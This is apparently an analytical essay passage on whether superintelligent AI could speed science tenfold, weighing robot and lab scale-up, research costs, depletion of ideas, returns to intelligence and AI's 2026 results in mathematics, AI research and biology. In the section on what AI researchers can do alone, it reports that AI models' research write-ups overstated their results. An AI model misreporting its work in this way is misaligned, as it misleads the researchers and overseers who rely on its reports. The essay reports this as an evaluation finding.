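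They also calculate how fast a robot could repay its cost. A $100,000 robot that works almost around the clock does about five times the hours of a person on a 40-hour week. If the person earns $50,000 a year, the robot's work is worth $250,000 a year. After $25,000 for electricity, maintenance and wear, the robot pays for itself in under six months. This shows how eager investors would be to buy robots, but it doesn't show how fast anyone could make them. The return would also fall as more robots drove down the price of manual work.

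In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026), a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, used the American government's tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others and of the buildings and machines each one owns. From these he estimated how fast the whole system could copy itself if machines replaced the workers and nearly all output went into expansion. Production would double about every year, or in well under two years once he allowed for construction time. If people consumed half of the output, it would double every 20 months. These figures assume American production methods from 2017 and no new inventions.

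Binder's result describes an economy that is already automated. Starting from today's economy, he expects total production to take several years to double. Electricity generation would double in about four years, and again in the next two. In a review of economic models, the economists Trammell and Korinek similarly find that automating production alone would dramatically raise growth, whereas automating research alone might not.

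The slow start matters greatly to a claim about ten years. Suppose laboratories and their equipment multiplied as fast as the rest of industry.

| Growth of laboratories | At the end of the decade | Average over the decade |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 2.5 years | 16× | 5.5× |
| Doubling every 20 months | 64× | 15× |
| No growth for three years, then doubling every 20 months | 18× | 4.5× |

If experiments limited progress, the average in the last column would matter most. A three-year delay cuts it from 15 to 4.5, so scientists would have to learn more than twice as much from each experiment as they do today to make progress ten times as fast. That seems possible with a superintelligence, but this simple calculation leaves out depletion.

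There are good reasons to expect some delay. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, estimated that companies made only about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. A new factory takes six to nine months to build in China at best, and usually more than two years in the West. Most parts are plentiful, but current supplies of the precision gears that sit between a motor and a joint would limit production to about 500,000 humanoids a year. War is the closest precedent for a sudden rise in demand. During the Second World War, the annual growth of American fighter plane production rose from 1.25-fold to 2.8-fold, but the country needed four years to build a synthetic rubber industry.

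If demand for robots surged at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière think production of 5 to 10 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030 is plausible. That is far too few to replace the world's manual workers, but it might be enough for science. Seven million robots, each working as many hours as five people, would provide the equivalent of 3.5 full-time assistants for every human researcher in the world. Denain and Rivière assume that people manage the expansion and that robots don't yet build robots, so production might grow faster with superintelligence. But the simpler robots that would be easiest to mass-produce might lack the dexterous hands that many laboratory tasks need.

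Mining is harder to speed up, since a new copper mine often takes more than ten years to go from discovery to production. Much of that time goes into surveys, finance and permits, which AI and willing governments could shorten. Binder points out that mining makes up only about 1% of output, so even a large rise in its costs would hardly slow growth, but this doesn't address the delays.

Governments might be unwilling to allow the necessary construction. Local opposition led companies to cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to Cunningham and colleagues. MacAskill and Moorhouse, like Binder, argue that such resistance could not last, because any country that waived its permit requirements would soon own most of the world's industry. This argument is strong for the long run, but in the first few years a permissive country would still depend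 on chips, machine tools and minerals from places that might be less permissive.

### What ten times as many experiments would cost

The United States spends about 3% of its GDP on research. Roughly 30% of that, or 0.9% of GDP, goes to buildings, instruments and materials. Ten times as many of these would cost 9% of GDP at present prices. If the extra experiments also needed ten times as many people at today's wages, the whole research budget would come to 30% of GDP.

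The lower figure is affordable, since the United States already spends about 18% of its GDP on health care. Paying it would be a political choice, and voters might well agree once extra experiments had produced a few cures. The higher figure would require research spending on roughly the scale of a world war. Affordability therefore depends largely on whether robots can do the manual work in laboratories cheaply.

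For the largest instruments, money may matter less than time. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, has proposed a new collider in a tunnel 91 kilometres long. The first stage would cost about 15 billion Swiss francs and would not start running until the later 2040s. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, companies now spend nearly $1 trillion a year on AI infrastructure, enough to pay for about fifty such colliders. But even with unlimited money, engineers would have to dig the tunnel and make thousands of powerful magnets before physicists could observe any collisions. Superintelligence could help most by designing a smaller machine that physicists could use to answer the same questions.

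A tenfold rise in demand for microscopes or chemicals would also raise their prices until suppliers could expand production. The market for memory chips is an example of demand raising prices in this way.

### Memory chips and borrowing in 2026

In December 2026 the market research firm IDC estimated that AI orders and long-term contracts tie up about half of memory makers' capacity (Mediasat, *IDC*, 2026). IDC expects the makers' revenue to grow four- to fivefold this year. Since little new capacity will open before 2028, most of that growth must come from higher prices rather than more chips. In the second quarter alone, average prices rose by 47% for working memory and 63% for storage memory.

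So far the memory shortage has hurt buyers of phones and computers more than AI companies. IDC expects the average smartphone to cost 28.7% more in 2026 than in 2025, and shipments to fall by 14%. It expects new factories to supply AI and servers first when they open, because those customers pay more. Some large cloud companies have already secured memory through 2030 and 2031, according to ChannelNews' *Smartphone Prices Could Jump 30% In 2027 As AI Fuels Memory Shortage* (2026).

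AI can therefore keep growing for a while by using chips that would have gone elsewhere, but only until it uses them all. If AI already uses half of the memory, getting the rest would allow only one more doubling. Further growth would have to come from new factories or from chips that do more with less memory.

Money is less obviously scarce. In November 2025 Anthropic announced a $50 billion plan for computing infrastructure, when its sales were running at less than $9 billion a year. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced nearly $50 billion of debt that investors have since supplied or promised for the plan, about $34.5 billion of it for chips and the rest for five data centres. Epoch AI concludes from this that finance is unlikely to be the next limit on the leading companies' growth.

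The terms of the loans are less reassuring. Broadcom, which supplies the chip systems, agreed to cover most of the losses on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic stopped paying. Investors lent only $4.5 billion without that protection, at 8.5% interest, compared with 5.75% on most of the protected loans. Google gave similar support for the data centres. Both guarantors profit from the growth that the debt finances, so a fall in demand for AI would hurt them at the same time as Anthropic and its lenders.

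The Information takes the opposite view, that capital is the main bottleneck in the AI build-out. It notes that a gigawatt of data centre capacity can cost $50 billion, and that meeting McKinsey's projection for 2030 could take nearly $7 trillion. The article introduces a discussion with executives of cloud companies. These companies have to raise such sums, so the executives know the difficulty well but may not be typical.

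Both views could be right about different periods. Doubling computing power every year for a decade, as in MacAskill and Moorhouse's conservative scenario, would be affordable at first. If computation per dollar kept improving 1.5-fold a year, its long-run rate, spending would have to grow by a third each year. Starting from $1 trillion, it would reach about $18 trillion in the tenth year, about 15% of current world output. Today's economy could hardly afford that, but AI might by then have made the economy several times larger, which would make the spending affordable.

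*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models this loop, in which AI raises output and the extra output pays for more research. In the simulation, fully automating software research and 5% of the work in other sectors makes growth explosive within six years. Bottlenecks do not change this result in the model if automation spreads fast enough. Spending on computing power would peak in the last few years of the decade, so the extra output would have to arrive by then.

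## Whether discoveries get harder as fast as researchers multiply

Making a century of progress in a decade would also use up a century's worth of easy discoveries. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) is the best-known attempt to measure how much harder research gets as knowledge grows.

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" treats the growth rate of a technology as the number of researchers multiplied by research productivity, which is the growth each researcher produces. It estimates the number of researchers by dividing research spending by the average pay of men with university degrees. This gives the number of researchers the money could have hired, even if some of it was spent on equipment.

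Figures for a whole economy can mislead, because a growing economy makes more kinds of product and may just be spreading its researchers more thinly across them. Bloom and colleagues therefore also studied single technologies. Under Moore's law, the density of computer chips doubled about every two years from the early 1970s, but by 2014 each doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. This is the fall in productivity that Thorstad mentions. Bloom and colleagues also found declining research productivity in farming, medicine and individual firms.

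American research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s without speeding up growth. From this, Bloom and colleagues estimated a depletion effect, β, of 3.1, assuming no duplication. At that value, each time the level of technology doubles, keeping it growing at the same rate takes nearly nine times the research effort. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* combines a lower β of 2.4 with a duplication effect of 0.75, which implies almost the same increase in effort.

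### Why both sides cite the same numbers

If β is 3.1, then after a century of normal progress, with technology at about three and a half times its present level, each further percentage point of growth would take about 48 times as much effort as it does today. Fitting that century into a decade means going ten times as fast, which would take about 480 times today's effort by the end of the decade, before allowing for duplicated work. The figure is higher for chips. At the rate seen since 1971, a century of doublings would raise the effort needed about 830-fold, so fitting those doublings into a decade would take about 8,300 times as many researchers.

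A sceptic can fairly conclude that a single large increase in research effort would not be enough, because progress would jump and then fade. But in the same record, people kept progress steady by steeply increasing their research effort. Human effort took more than 80 years to grow 23-fold because people take decades to raise and train. AI effort could grow as much in a few years if companies can keep adding chips and improving models.

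Whether ideas have become harder to find depends partly on how progress is measured. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a comment on an early version of the study, points out that 25 doublings made chips about 32 million times as dense. The early version estimated that the number of researchers rose 25-fold. The next doubling therefore took 25 times the effort of the first, but added 32 million times as much density. Measured by density added, each researcher achieved over a million times more than before. Percentage growth still seems the better measure here, since "a century of progress" means a century at the usual percentage rate.

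*Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) reports that other critics go further, arguing that ideas are becoming easier to produce, that the measurements are flawed, or that inventions have become less disruptive without research becoming less efficient. If the first two objections are right, the estimate of β is too high, and a tenfold speed-up would need less effort than these figures suggest.

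### Why research became more expensive

The simplest explanation is that researchers make the easy discoveries first. Superintelligence would face this problem as much as people do, because it would start from what people have already found.

In *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* (2009), the economist Benjamin Jones argued that as knowledge accumulates, each new generation has more to learn before it can add anything. He found that American inventors' age at first patent was rising by about 0.6 years per decade, and that inventors were working in larger teams and switching fields less often. On this account, the discoveries themselves need not be harder, but people spend more of their careers preparing to make them, and fewer know enough to connect distant fields.

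AI could largely escape the burden of knowledge. Every human researcher has to learn a field from the beginning, whereas a company can train a model once and copy it millions of times. One model can also know chemistry, statistics and medicine more deeply than any one person could know all three. If the burden of knowledge caused much of the decline in research productivity, AI would reverse some of that decline.

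A third explanation is that the average researcher has become less able. In *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, Ekerdt and Wu (2024) note that the share of American workers who do research rose from 0.6% in 1960 to 1.4% in 2017. If the most able people were already researchers in 1960, the newcomers would have lowered the average. Ekerdt and Wu estimate that average ability fell by 49%, mainly because far more people went to college.

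Ekerdt and Wu infer ability from pay. Earnings among graduates became more unequal as colleges expanded, as one would expect if the new graduates were less able than earlier ones. But Ekerdt and Wu acknowledge that they attribute the whole increase in inequality to this, and pay could have become more unequal for many other reasons. An appendix to a later version (Ekerdt and Wu 2026) adds more direct evidence. Young scientists and engineers scored lower on an aptitude test than an earlier generation had, while other workers did not. Inventors who first patented in the 2010s also received about 43% fewer citations than those who started in the 1980s, after adjusting for the year of each patent. Ekerdt and Wu concede that the burden of knowledge could explain part of the gap in citations.

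If average ability fell, true research effort grew more slowly than the number of researchers, and discoveries did not get harder as fast as they seemed to. Adjusting for this lowers Ekerdt and Wu's estimate of β from about 1.7 to 0.9. The 0.9 may be somewhat too low. It is based on the number of researchers growing 2.6% a year, or a little over fourfold in 57 years, but their paper also reports a sixfold rise, which would make β about 1.3.

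The table shows how much research effort would be needed, under each estimate, to make progress at ten times the normal rate once a century's worth of discoveries has been made. The figures leave out duplication.

| Estimate | Depletion effect (β) | Effort needed, compared with today |
|---|---|---|
| Bloom and colleagues, whole economy since the 1930s | 3.1 | about 480× |
| Ekerdt and Wu, constant ability | 1.7 | about 85× |
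| Ekerdt and Wu, falling ability | 0.9 | about 30× |
| No depletion | 0 | 10× |

Much of the gap between the first two rows comes from counting researchers differently and over different periods, so the effect of falling ability is the drop from 85 to 30. Adding copies of one AI would not cause this fall.

AI might also change which discoveries people attempt. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) reports Hill and Stein's finding that basic research shifted towards proteins with previously unknown structures after AlphaFold2 was released. It also describes two models by the economist Joshua Gans in which AI fills gaps between things people already know. In these models, modest AI raises growth when ideas are getting harder to find. Highly capable AI encourages scientists to explore further afield, which spreads knowledge more thinly and can slow growth. This could happen when scientists use AI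 as a tool, but it seems less of a danger with superintelligence, which could both explore new areas and fill the gaps this leaves.

### Whether intelligence itself has diminishing returns

All these estimates count researchers. A separate question is how much it helps to make each researcher smarter.

In March 2026 the AI researcher François Chollet, who designs tests of machine intelligence, argued that people wrongly imagine intelligence as a quantity like height, which can increase without limit. He thinks of it as the efficiency with which a mind turns information into useful knowledge. Efficiency has a maximum, so he compared improving intelligence to making a ball rounder. Polishing a rough ball helps a lot at first but makes little difference once the ball is nearly spherical. Chollet thinks the smartest people are close enough to the limit that machines could not go far beyond them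 in this respect.

Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, reach a similar conclusion with a different argument. They divide the economy into a physical part, which changes the world, and an intelligent part, which directs those changes. A better driver can use an excavator more efficiently, but even a perfect one can't make it dig faster than its engine allows. Their model combines physical capacity and intelligence the way Forethought's equation combines computing power and thinking. If neither can easily replace the other, even unlimited intelligence raises output only to a fixed multiple of physical capacity.

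This is a bottleneck argument rather than evidence that minds can't get much better. Its force depends on whether physical capacity stays fixed, and capacity would grow if robots built more laboratories. Kording and Marinescu also take their figure for the bottleneck's strength from studies of manufacturing, so Forethought's doubts about such figures apply here.

Their evidence that intelligence has diminishing returns is mixed. They cite a study in which cognitive ability was slightly lower among the very highest earners than among people just below them. But pay depends on luck, occupation and ambition, and is a poor measure of discovery. They also mention that the psychologist Lewis Terman rejected two future Nobel Prize winners from his long study of children with high IQs because their scores were too low. That gives at least as much reason to doubt the test as to doubt the value of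 intelligence. Computers are a better example, since they improved enormously yet added at most about one percentage point a year to economic growth. Still, the computers of the 1990s could do only a small part of a researcher's thinking.

Cunningham and colleagues write the effective research labour of AI as *C*^γ × *K*, where *C* is the capability of each AI, *K* is the number of AI researchers and γ is the return to capability. If γ is near zero, a smarter model adds little beyond what more copies of the old one could. They think the effect of capability on research effort is the hardest part of their model to measure, and suggest a randomised trial that compares how productive researchers are when they use AI of different capabilities.

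Even if Chollet is right, AI would still have speed, numbers and memory. The estimate that Amodei's 50 million geniuses would make 64 years of progress in a decade already assumed that they were no smarter than ordinary researchers. Chollet replies that people can get many of the same advantages from computers and other tools. That is only partly true, because a scientist with access to a million papers still has to read them one at a time and can think about only a few at once. A large team knows more than any of its members, but they have to explain their ideas to each other in words.

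The human brain also seems unlikely to be the upper limit. It runs on about 20 watts, has to fit through the birth canal, and uses cells that fire at most a few hundred times a second. Evolution shaped it long before anybody did science, so it probably isn't close to the best possible instrument for physics. People had studied chess for centuries, and computers still overtook the best players by a wide margin. In 2026 AI disproved the Jacobian conjecture, an algebra problem that mathematicians had failed to settle for 87 years. This doesn't show whether the AI reasoned better or just tried many more ideas, but mathematicians had clearly not reached the limit of what thinking could achieve.

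Chollet's view is more plausible for questions where the answer depends mostly on chance or on facts nobody has. Narayanan and Kapoor, for instance, predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting elections. Scientists have more freedom than election forecasters to choose questions with findable answers, and they can often collect the missing facts.

### Whether a field can run out of large discoveries

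When discoveries get harder to make, much as Bloom and colleagues measured, enough extra effort always brings further progress, but it can't help in a field that has no discoveries left. Explorers found the last continent in the nineteenth century, so even superintelligent explorers could not find another. Chemists have also found every element that occurs naturally on Earth in more than trace amounts.

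Physical limits can also end a line of improvement. The best silicon solar cells turn about 27% of sunlight into electricity, and the theoretical maximum for a single layer of silicon is about 29%. Engineers can still make the cells cheaper or add layers of other materials, but they can't double the efficiency of the basic cell. Moore's law could not continue for another century either, because fifty more doublings on a flat chip would shrink each transistor to about the size of a proton. No amount of research could produce that century of progress, so the 8,300-fold increase in effort that chips would need is irrelevant. Computing could still improve in other ways, such as through better algorithms or new kinds of machine.

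It is much harder to tell when a whole science is nearly finished. In 1894 the physicist Albert Michelson said that most of the underlying principles of physics had probably been firmly established. Within three years physicists had discovered X-rays, radioactivity and the electron. His mistake is a good reason to distrust such claims, but it doesn't prove that every science is inexhaustible. Science as a whole could still make a century of progress if several fields were exhausted, provided that new ones kept opening, as genetics and computer science did in the twentieth century.

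### What the next few years could show

The most useful trend to watch is how much research effort, from people and AI combined, it takes to make an advance of a given size. For chips, that effort has doubled about every ten years. If easy ideas are running out, the effort per advance should keep rising as progress accumulates, even when AI does most of the work. If progress in a field like chips became ten times faster, the effort per advance would then double about every year.

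If the burden of knowledge is the main reason discoveries get harder, AI should reduce the effort needed for an advance most in old fields where people need long training, and in problems that combine several specialisms. If the main reason is falling ability among researchers, the effort needed should rise more slowly once identical copies of an AI do most of the work, even in fields that need little training.

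The cleanest test of whether greater intelligence still leads to more discoveries would be in mathematics, where progress doesn't depend on experiments. Researchers could give successive AI models the same amount of computing power and the same list of open problems, making sure that no model had seen the solutions. If each new model solved many more problems than the last, returns to intelligence would still be high. If new models solved hardly any more, but running extra copies of an old model kept raising the number solved, Chollet would have a strong case, at least in mathematics.

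## What AI has done to the pace of research so far

So far AI has sped up mathematics enormously, AI research moderately, and the wider economy hardly at all. These systems are not superintelligent by the strict definition, so their record isn't a direct test of whether superintelligent AI could greatly accelerate science. But it shows which steps of the argument already hold in at least one area.

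### Mathematics and theoretical computer science

The blog post *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranks open problems in mathematics by how often papers mention them. AI, or people with heavy AI assistance, solved 32 of the top 100 in the six months to early December 2026. The previous record for a full year was four, and fewer than 32 were solved from 1992 to 2025.

Solving 32 problems in six months is a rate of 64 a year, which is 16 times the old record and at least 68 times the average since 1992. By this measure, mathematics has sped up far more than tenfold, but only for half a year. The measure can't show a much longer speed-up unless new problems are added, because the remaining 68 would last about a year at the same rate. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* argues that good conjectures are a limited resource, which mathematicians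 replenish while struggling with the old ones. If so, mathematics could run short of good questions unless AI learns to pose them too.

How often papers mention a problem also isn't the same as how much its answer matters. But among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI's results and a quarter of people's results from the previous decade. This weakens the common objection that AI mainly finds counterexamples, which can come from searching a very large number of cases.

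The hardest test was the Riemann hypothesis, which says that the important zeros of a certain function all lie on one line. If they do, mathematicians know how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Until October, nobody could rule out zeros in any strip of fixed width beside that line. Then an OpenAI model ruled out a quarter of the region in question (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, *On mass-produced math*, 2026). Six weeks later, Alpöge and Claude proved the whole hypothesis. A week before the proof, forecasters still expected one around 2035, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*.

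Alpöge did much of the work. He says he found the general approach by combining two ideas that worked in a simpler setting, and that Claude far outpaced him near the end. The first version was 17 million lines of computer-checkable code with no readable explanation, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*. Other people soon cut the code to 300,000 lines and then to 76,000, and Defector reports that Fields medallists are beginning to understand it.

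A second result concerns matrix multiplication, which is most of what AI chips do. With the school method, doubling the width and height of two square tables of numbers multiplies the steps needed to multiply them by eight, or 2³, so the exponent is 3. Decades of work had lowered the exponent to about 2.37. On 24 November OpenAI published a proof that the lowest possible exponent is 9/4, or 2.25, which means that doubling multiplies the steps by about 4.8. Mowshowitz notes in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that the new method isn't yet faster for tables of any practical size.

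The same paper contained another important theorem that OpenAI had not announced, so AI is evidently producing some theorems faster than people can recognise them. Two outside researchers, Or Zamir and Ryan Williams, noticed that one step gives a lower bound on the size of circuits that check a list for duplicates. Computer scientists had sought such a bound since the early 1970s. Zamir says it is unclear whether anybody at OpenAI had noticed, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem*.

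### Why mathematics moved first

Failed attempts cost little in mathematics. In October, OpenAI released results on 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems it had given its model. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI claimed full solutions to 63% of the 372 and solutions to special cases of another 27%. By that count, the model fully solved about 6% of the problems it attempted. Each result took the equivalent of about three hours of computing on OpenAI's public service, which Leech and colleagues very roughly price at $100 to $1,000. If failed attempts cost about the same, each full solution cost between $1,700 and $17,000, or at most a few months of a mathematician's salary.

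Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) pointed out that OpenAI has not disclosed which problems the model failed to solve. This makes tests that fix the problems in advance valuable. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom selected 68 open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős and gave five publicly available or recent AI models $300 for each problem. The models had to work without human help and write their proofs in Lean. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3%), and the other four models solved none.

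An AI model can be useful in mathematics even if 19 out of 20 of its proofs are wrong, because a computer can check proofs in Lean and discard the failures. Without such checks, somebody would have to read every proof. People still have to confirm that the code states the right problem, but that is usually far less work than checking hundreds of pages of argument. Mathematics also needs no laboratory, and a new theorem can be used in another proof the same day. Automatic checks also help developers train the models, since a model can attempt millions of problems and learn from the attempts that succeed.

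This record is strong evidence against the view that no science could ever go ten times faster. It also counts against Chollet's view that greater intelligence has stopped helping. OpenAI had been giving its models open problems for more than a year, and its *Perplexity and Intelligence* says that groundbreaking results began when the company switched to a better underlying model. This isn't decisive evidence against Chollet, because OpenAI did not report what the older model could have done with much more computing power.

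None of this has affected technology yet. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) knew of no direct practical implications of the October results, but he had no doubt that mathematicians who understood the new ideas would find uses for some of them.

### AI research

AI research is a useful intermediate case because much of it is mathematics and programming, but its experiments take time and expensive chips. Several competing measures of progress in the field give very different results.

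The largest figure comes from pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. OpenAI's published losses on a sample of its own code fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4, and to below 0.8 for its recent models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) that loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025.

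OpenAI attributes most of the sevenfold speed-up to long-term research and investment in computing power, and only a smaller part to automation, although AI has contributed to the design of its newest models. The earlier period is also a poor baseline. Mowshowitz observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. OpenAI's models improved greatly in those years, but through later stages of training that this measure does not capture. He also mentions the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the curve is an artefact of how OpenAI measured it.

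METR's investigation at Anthropic comes closer to isolating the effect of AI. For 11 weeks its researchers examined internal data and interviewed staff. They measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index and estimated that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and it attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reported. Eighty per cent of the extra 0.9 is 0.72, so AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast.

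METR considers these numbers very uncertain and estimates the overall acceleration at 1.3 to 3 times. The index covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, which may exaggerate the improvement, and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Outsiders also can't examine the evidence well, because Anthropic removed most of what METR considered most useful. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reported that Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the removal by saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster.

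Even so, a speed-up of about 1.7 is more than some well-informed people expected. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI risk researcher, had predicted 1.15 to 1.3 for the year, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

### Why individual gains look larger

In informal polls, Anthropic's employees gave a much higher estimate, that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR regards these polls as very weak evidence, but both figures could be right. If people worked 12 times as fast and the company's research went only 1.7 times as fast, Amdahl's law would imply that about 55% of the research process had not sped up at all. Waiting for training runs could account for part of that.

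Counting code gives an intermediate result. Anthropic reported that its staff added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues that this implies each researcher's output more than doubled if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, but others at METR disagree.

There are good reasons to distrust people's estimates of their own productivity. In a survey by METR (2026), technical workers thought that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable a year later. But in a randomised trial that METR ran in early 2025, experienced software developers took 19% longer to complete tasks with AI than without it, even though they believed it was making them faster.

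Newer AI probably saves developers time. In a follow-up, METR (2026) estimated that tasks took 18% less time with AI for developers from the first trial and 4% less for new recruits, though both estimates were compatible with no effect. The true saving could be much larger, because the trial tended to lose the developers and tasks that would have gained most from AI. This problem will get worse as AI improves, since fewer people will agree to work without it.

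### What AI researchers can do alone

AI has done much worse at making discoveries in machine learning unaided. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had never seen. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models' write-ups overstated the results. Two newer models did better, but they had already seen the method.

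Kirgis and colleagues (2026) ran a more open-ended test, with a similar outcome, in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents the questions behind two unpublished papers and asked the researchers who wrote those papers to review the agents' work. The agents handled all the engineering, but the reviewers rejected both of the agents' papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6 and citing badly chosen experiments, no new contribution and nearly unreadable prose. One agent tried a few signals from inside a model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could work.

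Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew they were judging AI's attempts at their own projects. But they describe failures of judgement, which an easily scored test can miss. A companion article, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, points out that most tests of AI research have this weakness.

METR found that AI models made little progress even on a task with a clear score. Volunteers in the "NanoGPT speedrun" compete to train a small language model as quickly as possible, and have cut the time from 45 minutes to under two. METR estimated that a further 1% improvement takes about $2,500 worth of human work. It gave six AI models up to $10,000 per attempt, enough to pay people for an improvement of about 4%. The two best models, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, achieved about 1% and 1.5%, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. Developers have since released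 stronger models.

These results are compatible with a 1.7-fold speed-up at Anthropic, because its researchers use AI mainly as an assistant. The researchers choose the questions and notice when an experiment makes no sense, while AI writes the code and runs the analyses. The failures are weak evidence about a superintelligence, which would have better judgement. But the first step of the argument requires AI that can do nearly all research tasks, and the failures show that AI cannot yet do this even in a field that needs almost no manual work.

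OpenAI thinks this could change suddenly. Its post compares pretraining research with mathematics and suggests that an avalanche of advances could conceivably come as soon as 2027, because researchers in the field have often overlooked simple ideas for years. The comparison is reasonable as far as ideas go, but OpenAI concedes that pretraining depends more on experiments than mathematics does. Large training experiments also cost more than checking a proof by computer.

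### Biology and physics

In biology, AI has mostly helped people decide what to test. FutureHouse, a nonprofit laboratory, built a system called Robin and asked it to find a treatment for dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. Robin read the literature, suggested helping cells at the back of the eye clear away debris, and proposed drugs that might do this. People tested the drugs on cells in a dish. Robin then analysed the results and proposed a second round of drugs. The best candidate from that round was ripasudil, which Japanese doctors already prescribe for glaucoma.

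The project took about two and a half months from the initial idea to a finished manuscript. No comparable team did the same work without Robin, so we don't know how much time it saved. Even if the work would have taken people two years, trials and review usually take another eight, so Robin would have made the whole path to a treatment only 1.2 times as fast. Ripasudil's existing safety record might shorten the trials, however.

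Google's AI co-scientist, a group of AI agents that propose and criticise hypotheses, seemed to save much more time. José Penadés and his colleagues at Imperial College London had spent about a decade working out how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria. They found that the DNA uses the tails of different viruses to travel. Before publishing this, they put the question to the system, and within two days it ranked the same explanation first.

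Ten years is about 1,800 times as long as two days, but the two periods cover different work. Penadés's team had to think of the explanation and prove it with experiments, whereas the AI only had to propose it. The AI also had a head start, because the team had published a paper in 2023 showing that the DNA takes tails from viruses. The fair comparison is with a biologist who had read that paper and had two days to think.

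A smaller experiment is more informative about judgement because it measured how often ideas hold up when tested. Gary Peltz at Stanford University asked the co-scientist for drugs that might treat liver fibrosis (scarring of the liver). He tested three of its suggestions and two of his own on liver tissue grown in the laboratory. Two of the AI's drugs reduced the scarring, and neither of his did. With only five drugs, luck could easily explain the difference.

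The record in physics is also mixed. According to Defector, many physicists now rely on AI for calculations, but an OpenAI researcher used 400 million tokens (words and parts of words) without producing a realistic quantum theory of gravity.

### The whole economy

Productivity figures show almost no effect from AI so far. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), the economist Jason Furman called the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large". He estimated that building data centres had raised American GDP by about 0.3%, but that increase comes from spending on AI rather than from AI's discoveries.

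Optimists and sceptics should both have expected this, because discoveries take time to affect productivity. Factory owners, for example, took decades to benefit from electricity. The first commercial power stations opened in the early 1880s, but in 1900 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the power driving machinery in American factories. The large gains came in the 1920s, after owners had redesigned their factories around the new motors.

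Even an immediate effect would be hard to see. If AI research and a few similar fields accounted for a tenth of technological progress, their pace doubled at the start of 2026, and businesses used every advance at once, productivity growth would rise from 1.25% a year to about 1.4%. Productivity growth often changes by more than a percentage point from one year to the next for unrelated reasons.

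Low productivity growth in 2026 is therefore about equally likely whether or not superintelligence would transform science, so it is little evidence either way. A sudden rise would also be inconclusive, because companies could become more productive by using AI for accounting and customer service while science continued at its old pace.

### Does the pattern extend to other fields?

Progress has sped up most where people can check an answer easily. If that pattern continued, it would not produce a century of progress in a decade across all fields. Suppose, generously, that fields like mathematics make up a tenth of research and go 16 times as fast, while everything else goes 1.2 times as fast. The average speed-up would be about 2.7. If the products of different fields can't replace one another, so that the slower fields hold back the rest, the overall speed-up would be about 1.3.

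Whether the pattern would continue depends on its cause. The table shows how much a correct answer costs when each AI attempt costs $300 and one attempt in 20 is right, and how much two kinds of improvement would help. The prices are illustrative.

| Cost of checking one attempt | Cost per correct answer | If AI became ten times cheaper | If half of its attempts were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 (a computer checks a proof) | $6,200 | $800 | $620 |
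| $5,000 (an expert spends a week) | $106,000 | $100,600 | $10,600 |
| $100,000 (a laboratory runs an experiment) | $2,006,000 | $2,000,600 | $200,600 |

Cheaper AI helps a lot with proofs but hardly at all with experiments, while better judgement helps equally in every row of the table. The gains in mathematics so far owe a lot to cheap attempts, since OpenAI's model could fail on more than nine-tenths of its problems and still produce hundreds of results. The advantage of cheap attempts doesn't carry over to medicine, but a superintelligence's judgement might.

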